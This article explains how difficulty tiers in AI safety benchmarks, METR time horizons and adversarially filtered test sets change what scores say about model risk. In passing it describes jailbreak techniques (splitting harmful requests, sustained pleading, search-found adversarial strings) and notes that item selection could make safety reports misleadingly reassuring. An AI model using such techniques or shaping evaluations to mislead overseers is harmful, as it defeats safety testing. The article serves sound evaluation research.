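# How Difficulty Levels in AI Safety Benchmarks Shape Conclusions about Model Risk

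## What a safety score measures and why test items are sorted by difficulty

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, called items, with a rule for scoring how an AI model responds to them. Each item is a request, a question or a task. Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmarks to compare models and to judge how much harm a model might do. Many benchmarks sort their items into tiers, which their designers label by difficulty, with names such as "standard" and "hard" or "apprentice" and "expert". A model's score depends on which tiers the test includes and in what proportions, so a low rate of harmful answers can come from a safe model or from an easy set of items. The central question about tiers is whether a gain on hard items amounts to progress in safety, and whether a bad result on them amounts to danger in use.

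### Items, graders and scores

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. The team wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and inserted them into 32 templates to produce items such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "Should I make a bomb?" This gave them 43,090 items in seven hazard categories. Thirteen chat models answered every item, producing 560,170 responses. The team graded these automatically with LlamaGuard, a language model built to flag unsafe text, which flagged 4.8% of them. For each category, the team converted the percentage of a model's responses that were flagged into a grade on a five-point scale from low to high risk. Each model's overall grade was its worst category grade.

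Graders make mistakes, and these affect the score. Vidgen and colleagues had three people label 1,320 of the responses, half of which LlamaGuard had flagged as unsafe. LlamaGuard matched the majority label 70.4% of the time, and people judged only 54.2% of the flagged responses to be unsafe. The test items were also deliberately short, plainly worded and free of tricks, because they represented users with no skill at getting around a model's safeguards. The team therefore warned that a good result shows only that the test found no weakness.

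*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of items with one of two outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. The usual headline number is thus a pass rate or failure rate, which counts every item equally, however hard the item is and however bad a failure on it would be.

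### Two kinds of test, and why "harder" cuts both ways

The meaning of a pass depends on what the test measures. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, or behavioural tendencies. A model that can teach somebody to make a bioweapon but declines to has the capability without the propensity. A behaviour test measures how a model tends to act, for instance whether it refuses harmful requests, so failure signals danger. Success is the warning sign on a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can do something harmful.

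HarmBench is a behaviour test made up of 400 harmful requests on topics such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. It is part of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard on which two language models grade every response. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the leaderboard's results for 81 models, counting a response as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks. On average, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on three other sets of harmful requests, but only 67% on HarmBench. Someone who saw only the other three results would think these models refuse nearly everything they should, even though about a third of their HarmBench responses fell short of full marks.

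Difficulty probably does not explain all of that gap, since a quarter of the HarmBench items ask for copyrighted text, which is a different kind of request from asking for a weapon. A cleaner comparison keeps the request and changes only its wording. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with eight systems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on prompts rewritten to get past safeguards, although three of the systems did better on the rewritten prompts. Models tested on the same benchmark may also have faced different versions of it. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a data page from a Stanford laboratory, HELM Safety gives each HarmBench request to the model directly, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack.

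Behaviour tests also cover the opposite fault, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives the example "how do I kill a Python process?", which is a question about stopping a computer program. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the two rates need to be reported together. Anthropic did this in July 2026, reporting that its model Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

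On a dangerous-capability test the arithmetic is the same and the reading flips. The security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware. As Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports, the model solved 86 of them, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The tiers look like this:

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
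|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In the Elite row alone, neither model looks dangerous and the two show no difference. The Easy row shows a success rate more than four times as high. Irregular judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, because Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on Medium or Hard.

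Harder items make a model look less safe on a behaviour test but less dangerous on a dangerous-capability test. A developer could therefore make a report more reassuring, without falsifying any results, by choosing easy items for the behaviour test and very hard items for the capability test.

A new model can also be both safer in behaviour and more dangerous in capability than an earlier one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including ones that human testers wrote to provoke bad answers, while Irregular's results show that Astra is more dangerous in capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality, as rated by users in head-to-head comparisons, and their safety on its own behaviour test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes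 separate uses for the two measurements: testers look for dangerous capabilities first, and then need to know the system's propensity to use them in order to judge how likely harm is.

### The headline score is a weighted average

When a benchmark has tiers and reports one number, that number is

$$S = \sum_t w_t \, p_t$$

where $w_t$ is the share of the items that belong to tier $t$ (the shares add up to 1) and $p_t$ is the model's pass rate on that tier. The pass rates depend on the model. The shares are the designer's choice.

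Take a model that passes 99% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the benchmark is easy, the score is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60 = 91.2%. If the benchmark is half easy and half hard, the score is 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 = 79.5%. The model has not changed at all, and its score has fallen by nearly 12 points. The mix can change a ranking as well. Model B in the table below is a little worse on easy items and a good deal better on hard ones:

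| | Easy items | Hard items | Score, 80/20 mix | Score, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 75% | 91.0% | 85.0% |

On the first mix the two are practically tied, with A just ahead. On the second, B leads by 5.5 points.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case, in which each item has its own position on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and the score is the model's average performance over those positions. It also proves a limit on how much a benchmark can distort the comparison between two models. If the gap between the models changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difficulty, then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the intended mix of difficulties by at most $L \times W$. Here $W$ is the distance between the benchmark's mix and the intended one, measured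 by how much of the weight would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one into the other. If the gap on the intended mix is larger than $L \times W$, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

That guarantee requires someone to specify the intended mix of difficulties. Sun and colleagues use an even spread over all difficulties as the default when nothing better is known, and 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined were 0.10 or more away from it. Those benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, medicine and other fields outside safety. There is no particular reason to prefer an even spread for safety benchmarks, because the mix that matters is the one that users and attackers produce.

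*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied only how items were sampled into a general benchmark, and each model's accuracy moved over a range averaging 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The models' rankings also changed. Scores on safety tests can differ enough between difficulty levels to produce larger swings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks at four levels, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 99% at the second-highest level, practitioner, and 71.4% at the highest, expert. A mix of 80% practitioner and 20% expert tasks would give a score of 93.5%, while an even split would give 85.2%. Because the test measures a dangerous capability, the even split would make GPT-5.5 look less dangerous.

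Sometimes each difficulty tier's share of a benchmark depends only on the sizes of the available datasets. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines existing collections into a validation set for refusal of harmful requests, with 994 easy items, 5,694 medium and 2,000 hard. Pooling the three tiers into one score would give the medium tier 66% of the weight because it has the most items. Reporting each tier separately avoids this problem but makes it less convenient to compare the safety of different models.

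### Why designers sort items, and how

One reason to sort test items by difficulty is to keep a hard tier that can still tell the leading models apart. Once they all pass nearly all the easy items, those items no longer distinguish between them, which is called saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this formally. In its model, an item separates leading models best when its difficulty is close to their capability, so the hardest items become the most useful for comparison as models improve.

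Knowing how difficult each item is also helps testers compare models at any level and spend less on testing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that an item carries the most statistical information about a model when its difficulty is near the model's ability. A tester who knows roughly how able a model is can skip items it is almost certain to pass or fail. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which is about shrinking benchmarks to fewer items, measures an item's difficulty by the share of models that answer it correctly. The savings can matter a good deal for tests in which a model works for a long time. A single run of one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI averaged ten runs per model.

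Designers also match tiers to levels of threat. The 70 shorter hacking tasks in AISI's comparison are split into 18 for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years and 8 for an expert with more than ten. The success rate on one of these tiers gives some idea of whose work the model could do, which a pooled percentage cannot. A change at the top is also easy to miss in the pooled figure, because a model that went from solving none of the expert tasks to solving all of them would gain only 11 points overall. Behaviour tests can be tiered in the same way, with plain requests representing the unskilled user whom Vidgen and colleagues had in mind and disguised requests representing someone who knows how to attack a model.

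All of this presupposes a way to decide which items are hard, and designers have three:

- They can go by people or by the task itself, rating an item by the time, skill or effort a person needs for it or by what the task demands.
- They can go by the failures of chosen models, as in adversarial filtering, which means keeping the items that those models fail.
- They can estimate difficulty statistically from a table of many models' answers, usually with item response theory (IRT), which places items and models on a common scale.

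AISI's tiers follow the first approach. OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, illustrates the second. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the benchmark's hard subset as prompts that still challenge strong models.

It is less clear what "hard" should mean for behaviour tests. Refusing a request takes no particular skill, so a model that complies has not failed for lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that measurement of propensities has lagged because the field lacked a simple formal model for them comparable to the one that pairs ability with difficulty for capabilities.

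Methods of measuring difficulty can also disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared IRT estimates with several human measures of difficulty and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. Two benchmarks could therefore draw in good faith on the same pool of items and still have few items in common in their "hard" tiers.

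## Difficulty measured by human effort or by what a task demands

Human-based difficulty is the time, skill or effort a person needs to complete an item. It makes a result meaningful to readers who have not seen the benchmark's items. They would learn little from a pass rate of 62%, but most can picture a task that takes a professional five hours. Human-based difficulty also stays the same when new models come out. Designers use it mostly in dangerous-capability tests, and they measure it by the fastest human team's time, a typical expert's time, or the experience a person would need.

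### Time to the first human solution

Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. *Cybench* (2024) orders the challenges by first solve time, the time the first successful team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The first team to solve a challenge earns extra points or prizes, so the times come from people who were trying hard to be fast.

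Cybench's solve times are rougher than they appear. For challenges from the hacking platform HackTheBox, Cybench looked at the eight teams that had solved everything, measured how long after the competition's start each team solved the challenge, and used the shortest time. This assumes that the teams began every challenge when the competition started. A team that left an easy challenge until last would record a long time for it, and taking the fastest of eight teams reduces that error but does not remove it. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare because the competitors differ.

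Some estimates of risk depend on this ordering. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a single Cybench task to represent what the best AI systems can do. One of its methods for choosing that task orders the tasks by first solve time and assumes that an AI can solve the first 48% of them. If the tasks the AI can actually solve are scattered through the list, the chosen task will be easier than some that it can solve and harder than some that it can't. This is a real concern because the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers Cybench tests of several models, cautions that the human-speed labels do not always match how AI models perform.

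### Levels of expertise

AISI sorts hacking tasks into tiers by who could do them. The lowest tier, technical non-expert, refers to someone like a data analyst, who has some technical background but knows little about cybersecurity. Expert tasks typically require deep knowledge of the field. When AISI compared open-weight models, it gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

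Models have improved quickly at these levels. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and 2025 was the first year in which any model AISI tested completed an expert-level task. GPT-5.5 has since averaged over 70% on expert-level tasks.

Levels of expertise are easy to explain to a policymaker, but they are coarse, and their boundaries vary between reports. The AISI trends report equates apprentice level with less than one year of experience, whereas the later comparison of open-weight models puts it at roughly one to three years. The same success rate on "apprentice" tasks therefore supports a slightly different claim in each document. The top level has only 8 tasks in the later comparison, so a model that goes from never solving one of them to always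 solving it raises its expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI also measures progress in units of time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI requires models to succeed 80% of the time at a given task length, a stricter standard than the one used in the best-known measurements of this kind.

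### METR's time horizons

Those measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

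From January 2026 until an update in November, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. These professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

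Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the AI succeeds. The fit chooses two numbers for each AI, $h$ and $\beta$, that make its actual results as probable as possible. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. On a graph, a reader finds it by following the 50% line across to the curve and then looking down to the task length below. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (Item response theory uses a curve of the same shape, with an estimated difficulty in place of human time.)

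Suppose that the fit gives $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6. The predictions are:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives an 80% horizon of $h / 4^{1/\beta}$, or about 1 hour and 11 minutes here. The same model therefore has a "12-hour" or a "1-hour" horizon, depending on how reliable it has to be. The 50% and 80% horizons are closer when the curve is steeper, and at $\beta$ = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

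The made-up model resembles a real one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When Kwa and colleagues wrote their paper, the best models had horizons of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of the year, and now thought this much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

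An interval that wide suggests that the set has too few long tasks to measure the model precisely. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, few are very long, and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

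METR changed its tasks in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks with much longer estimated human times, along with more open-ended ones. Paying several professionals to spend a month each on one task is expensive, so human times for longer tasks have to be estimated.

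### How solid the horizon figures are

Improving a model's results can lower its horizon. In one check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, because without occasional failures on trivial tasks the curve could drop more steeply. *How to game the METR plot* describes an older case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

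A few long tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction for this noise lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

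*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that some professionals never finish. Counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast capabilities are growing than of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, such as being able to do a skilled attacker's day of work.

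### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

An accurate human time is useful only if it helps predict how difficult a task will be for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They used the AIs' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AIs, then compared those estimates with human times. Overall, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the line was nearly flat, so a task that took people 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI, on average, than one that took them 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

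Tasks that take people the same amount of time also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI systems. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on most of them. The pattern holds across systems. If human time and a system's overall ability determined its odds of success, and repeated attempts were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would have expected all of a system's attempts at a task to have the same result in about 60% of cases. They had the same result in 83%. Much of the outcome must depend on features of the individual task that human time does not capture.

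In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord likewise notes that some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI quickly does other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time. The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks leave out much of this variety because they are self-contained, mostly about software, and easy for a computer to score.

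Human time predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, where the two had a low correlation. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One likely cause, suggested by METR's November update, is that training models by trial and error is harder when success is a matter of judgment than when a computer can check the work, as it can with code and mathematics. The update's new tasks included designing a test of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. How hard a task is for a model may therefore depend as much on how easily developers can train for it as on how long it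 takes a person.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* likewise found only weak correlations between human measures and model-based estimates. The study is about training, and it describes conflicting results on whether models trained only on easy examples do well on hard ones. Some earlier experiments found that easy data worked almost as well as hard data, and others found hard data better. The paper criticises much of this work for splitting items only into "easy" and "hard", and uses finer groups based purely on model behaviour. If the human labels had closely matched what models find difficult, the choice between human and model-based measures would have mattered less.

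Because of the mismatch, a model's failure on most practitioner-level tasks in a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence that it would fail expert-level ones. A developer who assumes that the model finds tasks difficult in the same order as people do might skip the expert tasks or take a score of zero on them for granted. In the FrontierCyber results, both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, which suggests that testers should run the upper tiers even when a model does badly on the lower ones.

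### Rating what a task demands

Another approach measures difficulty by what a task requires instead of how long it takes a human. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes increasing levels of demand for one kind of ability or knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, lists logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the ability to model other minds among the dimensions. A language model, GPT-4o, uses each rubric to rate every item from 0 to 5. Each item therefore gets a profile of demands, whereas METR's method gives it one number.

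Searching an enormous log file for one suspicious line and working out a new attack from first principles might each take a person four hours, so METR's method would treat them as equally difficult. A demand profile would rate the search high on attention and low on reasoning, and the attack the reverse. A model might do the search in seconds and fail at the attack.

Zhou and colleagues compare the profiles with a model's results to get a matching profile of its abilities. They also use the demand ratings, along with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to build an "assessor", a program that predicts whether a model will succeed on an item it has not yet attempted. They report high predictive power even for new tasks and benchmarks, unlike ordinary benchmark averages, which are little help in predicting the result on any single item. Such predictions would be valuable for safety testing,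 because nobody can test a model on every harmful task.

Because the ratings describe the item, they do not depend on which people or models took the test. But people chose the dimensions, partly because they are meaningful to people, and a language model assigns the levels, so its misjudgments become errors in the difficulty ratings. The profile also leaves out any obstacle for which nobody wrote a rubric. Behaviour tests depend on resisting pressure and deciding whether an answer would do harm, but none of the dimensions that *Scales++* lists covers either.

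### What makes a harmful request hard to refuse

A person can instantly refuse to explain how to make a bomb, with no training and hardly any thought. Refusing plainly harmful requests therefore ranks at the bottom of any difficulty scale based on human time or skill. Models still fail to refuse many of them, as the HarmBench results on the HELM Safety leaderboard showed, even though the leaderboard does not disguise the requests.

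Demand ratings do not solve the problem and can easily mislead. A rater who applied the rubrics to a request in the usual way would rate how hard it is to comply. Explaining how to make a bomb, for example, requires knowledge of chemistry that refusing does not. If a benchmark ranked its requests this way, only a very capable model could answer those in the top tier, and a weak model might look safe on them simply because its answers were useless.

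"Hard" has to mean something else here, and there are at least four candidates. A request may disguise its purpose, so that the model has to recognise what the user is after. It may be ambiguous, so that reasonable people would disagree about whether to answer. The user may apply pressure, by pleading, arguing or threatening. Or the prompt may have cost an attacker a lot of effort to find. The table gives rough ratings for five invented requests:

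| Request | Disguise | Ambiguity | Pressure | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question about making a bomb | None | None | None | Seconds |
| The same question, broken into ten innocent-looking ones | High | Some | None | An hour |
| "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" | None | High | None | Seconds |
| The plain question, then thirty messages of pleading | None | None | High | Half an hour |
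| The plain question plus a meaningless string of characters that a computer search found to weaken refusals | None | None | None | A day |

Each column ranks a different request highest. Each kind of difficulty also requires something different from a model. Seeing through a disguise depends partly on capability, so a more capable model may do better at it, but it may also be better at understanding disguised requests that would baffle a weaker model. Resisting thirty messages of pleading takes no cleverness, since the user's aim was clear from the first line. The ambiguous question may not have a right answer, and a model that refuses it could equally be over-refusing. The string of characters would pose no difficulty for a person.

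Even when only one kind of difficulty is considered, requests that are harder for one model can be easier for another. In MLCommons's comparison, for example, three systems handled the rewritten prompts better than the plain ones.

Attacker effort is the candidate closest to the measures used for hacking tasks, because a tester can time it. AISI's red-teamers, who attack models to test them, needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safety rules across many kinds of request) for earlier models. Computer Weekly reports that this rose to several hours over multiple generations. That is good evidence that safeguards have improved against skilled attackers. But the hours measure how well a particular model resisted, not a fixed level of difficulty for the finished prompt, which a different model might refuse at once. And once somebody has published the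 prompt, a person with no skill can paste it in, so the effort of finding it is a poor guide to who will use it later.

A designer who builds a "hard" tier for a refusal benchmark has to say what makes it hard, because models could improve steadily at refusing disguised requests and still give in to a user who keeps asking.

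## Keeping the items that a chosen model fails

A designer can build a hard tier without saying what makes its items hard. The simplest way is adversarial filtering, which keeps the items that a chosen model, the filter model, fails. The resulting difficulty is model-relative, meaning an item counts as hard because certain models fail it, for whatever reason. The method takes little effort and is good at finding items that give models trouble. But a score on a filtered test depends partly on the filter model, so readers can't treat it like a score on an ordinary test.

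### How filtering works

Adversarial filtering comes from tests of language understanding, where researchers worried that models were scoring well for the wrong reasons. If the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest one, for example, a model can do well without understanding the question. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm named AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, to remove items that such accidental patterns give away. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite catches even patterns that nobody had noticed beforehand. It works as follows:

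1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then throw that part away. *WinoGrande* used up 6,000 of its 53,000 items in this way.
2. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the item's content.
3. Pick a random subset of the items and train a linear classifier on it. This is a very simple program that predicts the right answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Have it predict the answers to all the items outside the subset. Repeat this many times with new random subsets.
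4. Score each item by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions for that item.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores and return to step 3 with the rest. Stop when a round finds few items to remove.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to questions about the order of events, training 20 classifiers and removing every item that scored above 0.8. Suppose an item falls outside the random training subset in 12 of the 20 runs. If the classifiers answer it correctly in 11 of those 12 runs, it scores 0.92 and is removed, but with only 7 correct answers it scores 0.58 and is kept. AFLite takes far less computation than an earlier form of adversarial filtering because it retrains only the classifiers, not a full language model, in every round.

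AFLite requires items with different right answers, since otherwise its classifiers have nothing to predict. In a refusal benchmark, the right response to every harmful request is to refuse. Designers of safety benchmarks have therefore filtered more directly, by running one or more models on the candidate items and choosing items based on which models failed them.

In another variant, paid writers create new items until the filter model fails. They see at once whether the model got each item right, and they have an incentive to submit ones it gets wrong. ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, used this method in three rounds, each against a model trained on the data from earlier rounds. Writers can find weaknesses that no item in an existing pool would reveal, but they can also learn the quirks of the one model they are writing against.

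### Two equal models, two different scores

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 items, including 50 that both fail. Both score 90%. A designer then keeps only the 100 items that A failed. Model A scores 0% on the new test by construction, and B scores 50%. If the designer had kept the items that B failed instead, A would have scored 50% and B 0%.

Filtering can also put a worse model ahead of a better one. Model C in this table fails 150 items, but only 30 of them are among A's failures:

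| | Failures, all 1,000 items | Score, all items | Failures, A's 100 items | Score, filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 100 | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| Model C | 150 | 85% | 30 | 70% |

If $F_A$ is the set of items that A fails and $F_M$ is the set that another model $M$ fails, then $M$'s score on the filtered test is

$$S_M = 1 - \frac{|F_A \cap F_M|}{|F_A|}$$

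The fraction is the share of A's failed items that $M$ also fails. $M$'s failures on other items don't count, so C's other 120 failures don't affect its result. A model therefore does better on the filtered test if it fails different items from A.

Still, the overlap is some evidence of difficulty. If the failures of A and B were unrelated, B would fail only about 10 of the 100 items that A failed, because it fails 10% of items overall. It fails 50, so many of these items must be hard for both models. A filtered test mixes items that are hard for models in general with items that are hard only for the filter model, and we cannot work out the proportions from B's score alone.

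Chance adds a further problem. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In the extreme case, A has a 10% chance of failing each item on any run. A fails about 100 items on the first run, and the designer keeps those. Because A failed them only by chance, it fails about 10 of them on a second run and scores 90%.

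Real models lie in between. Suppose that A always fails 50 items, has a 10% chance of failing each of another 500, and always passes the rest. It again fails about 100 items on the first run. When A takes the filtered test, it fails the 50 items it always fails and about 5 of the others, so it scores about 45%. A developer who compared this with the first run's score on the same items would see a rise from 0% to 45%, even though the model had not changed. Running the filter model several times and keeping only the items it usually fails would remove most of this effect.

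### An experiment with 18 filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on real tests, using four datasets and 18 language models that were small by later standards. In two of the datasets, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers used each model in turn as the filter for AFLite, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered dataset. They also changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training items, not from the test items they were filtering.

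Filtering made the tests harder for all the models, and stronger filter models made them harder still. On one sentence-pair dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score 33%. So the filter had found items that were hard for models in general, which was its inventors' main goal.

The order of the models, however, changed from one filter to another, and on the sentence-pair datasets the strongest filters changed it greatly. Some of this is noise, since eighteen models spread over a range of ten points are on average about 0.6 points apart, while a score of 40% on a test of 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order still depended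 on the filter.

Models also dropped further when the filter had been developed from the same pretrained base model. None of them rose in the ranking, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. This is a milder form of model A's problem, because each tested model had since been trained separately from the filter and no longer failed exactly the same items.

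The most awkward finding for safety benchmarks is that people agreed less about the labels of items that survived filtering. Five people had judged each test item in the sentence-pair datasets, and they mostly agreed about the items that AFLite removed in its first round. The stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the surviving items. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

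Filtering with a more accurate model can produce a worse test. If 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong answer in the key, a model that gets 95% of the sound items right fails 49 of them, and it is also marked wrong on the 20 bad items because it answers them correctly. The filtered test then has 69 items, and 29% of them have the wrong key. A model that gets 99% of the sound items right fails only about 10 of them but is marked wrong on the same 20 bad items, so two-thirds of its filtered test has the wrong key. A refusal benchmark is likely to start with doubtful labels on more than 2% of its items, because harmfulness is often a matter of judgment.

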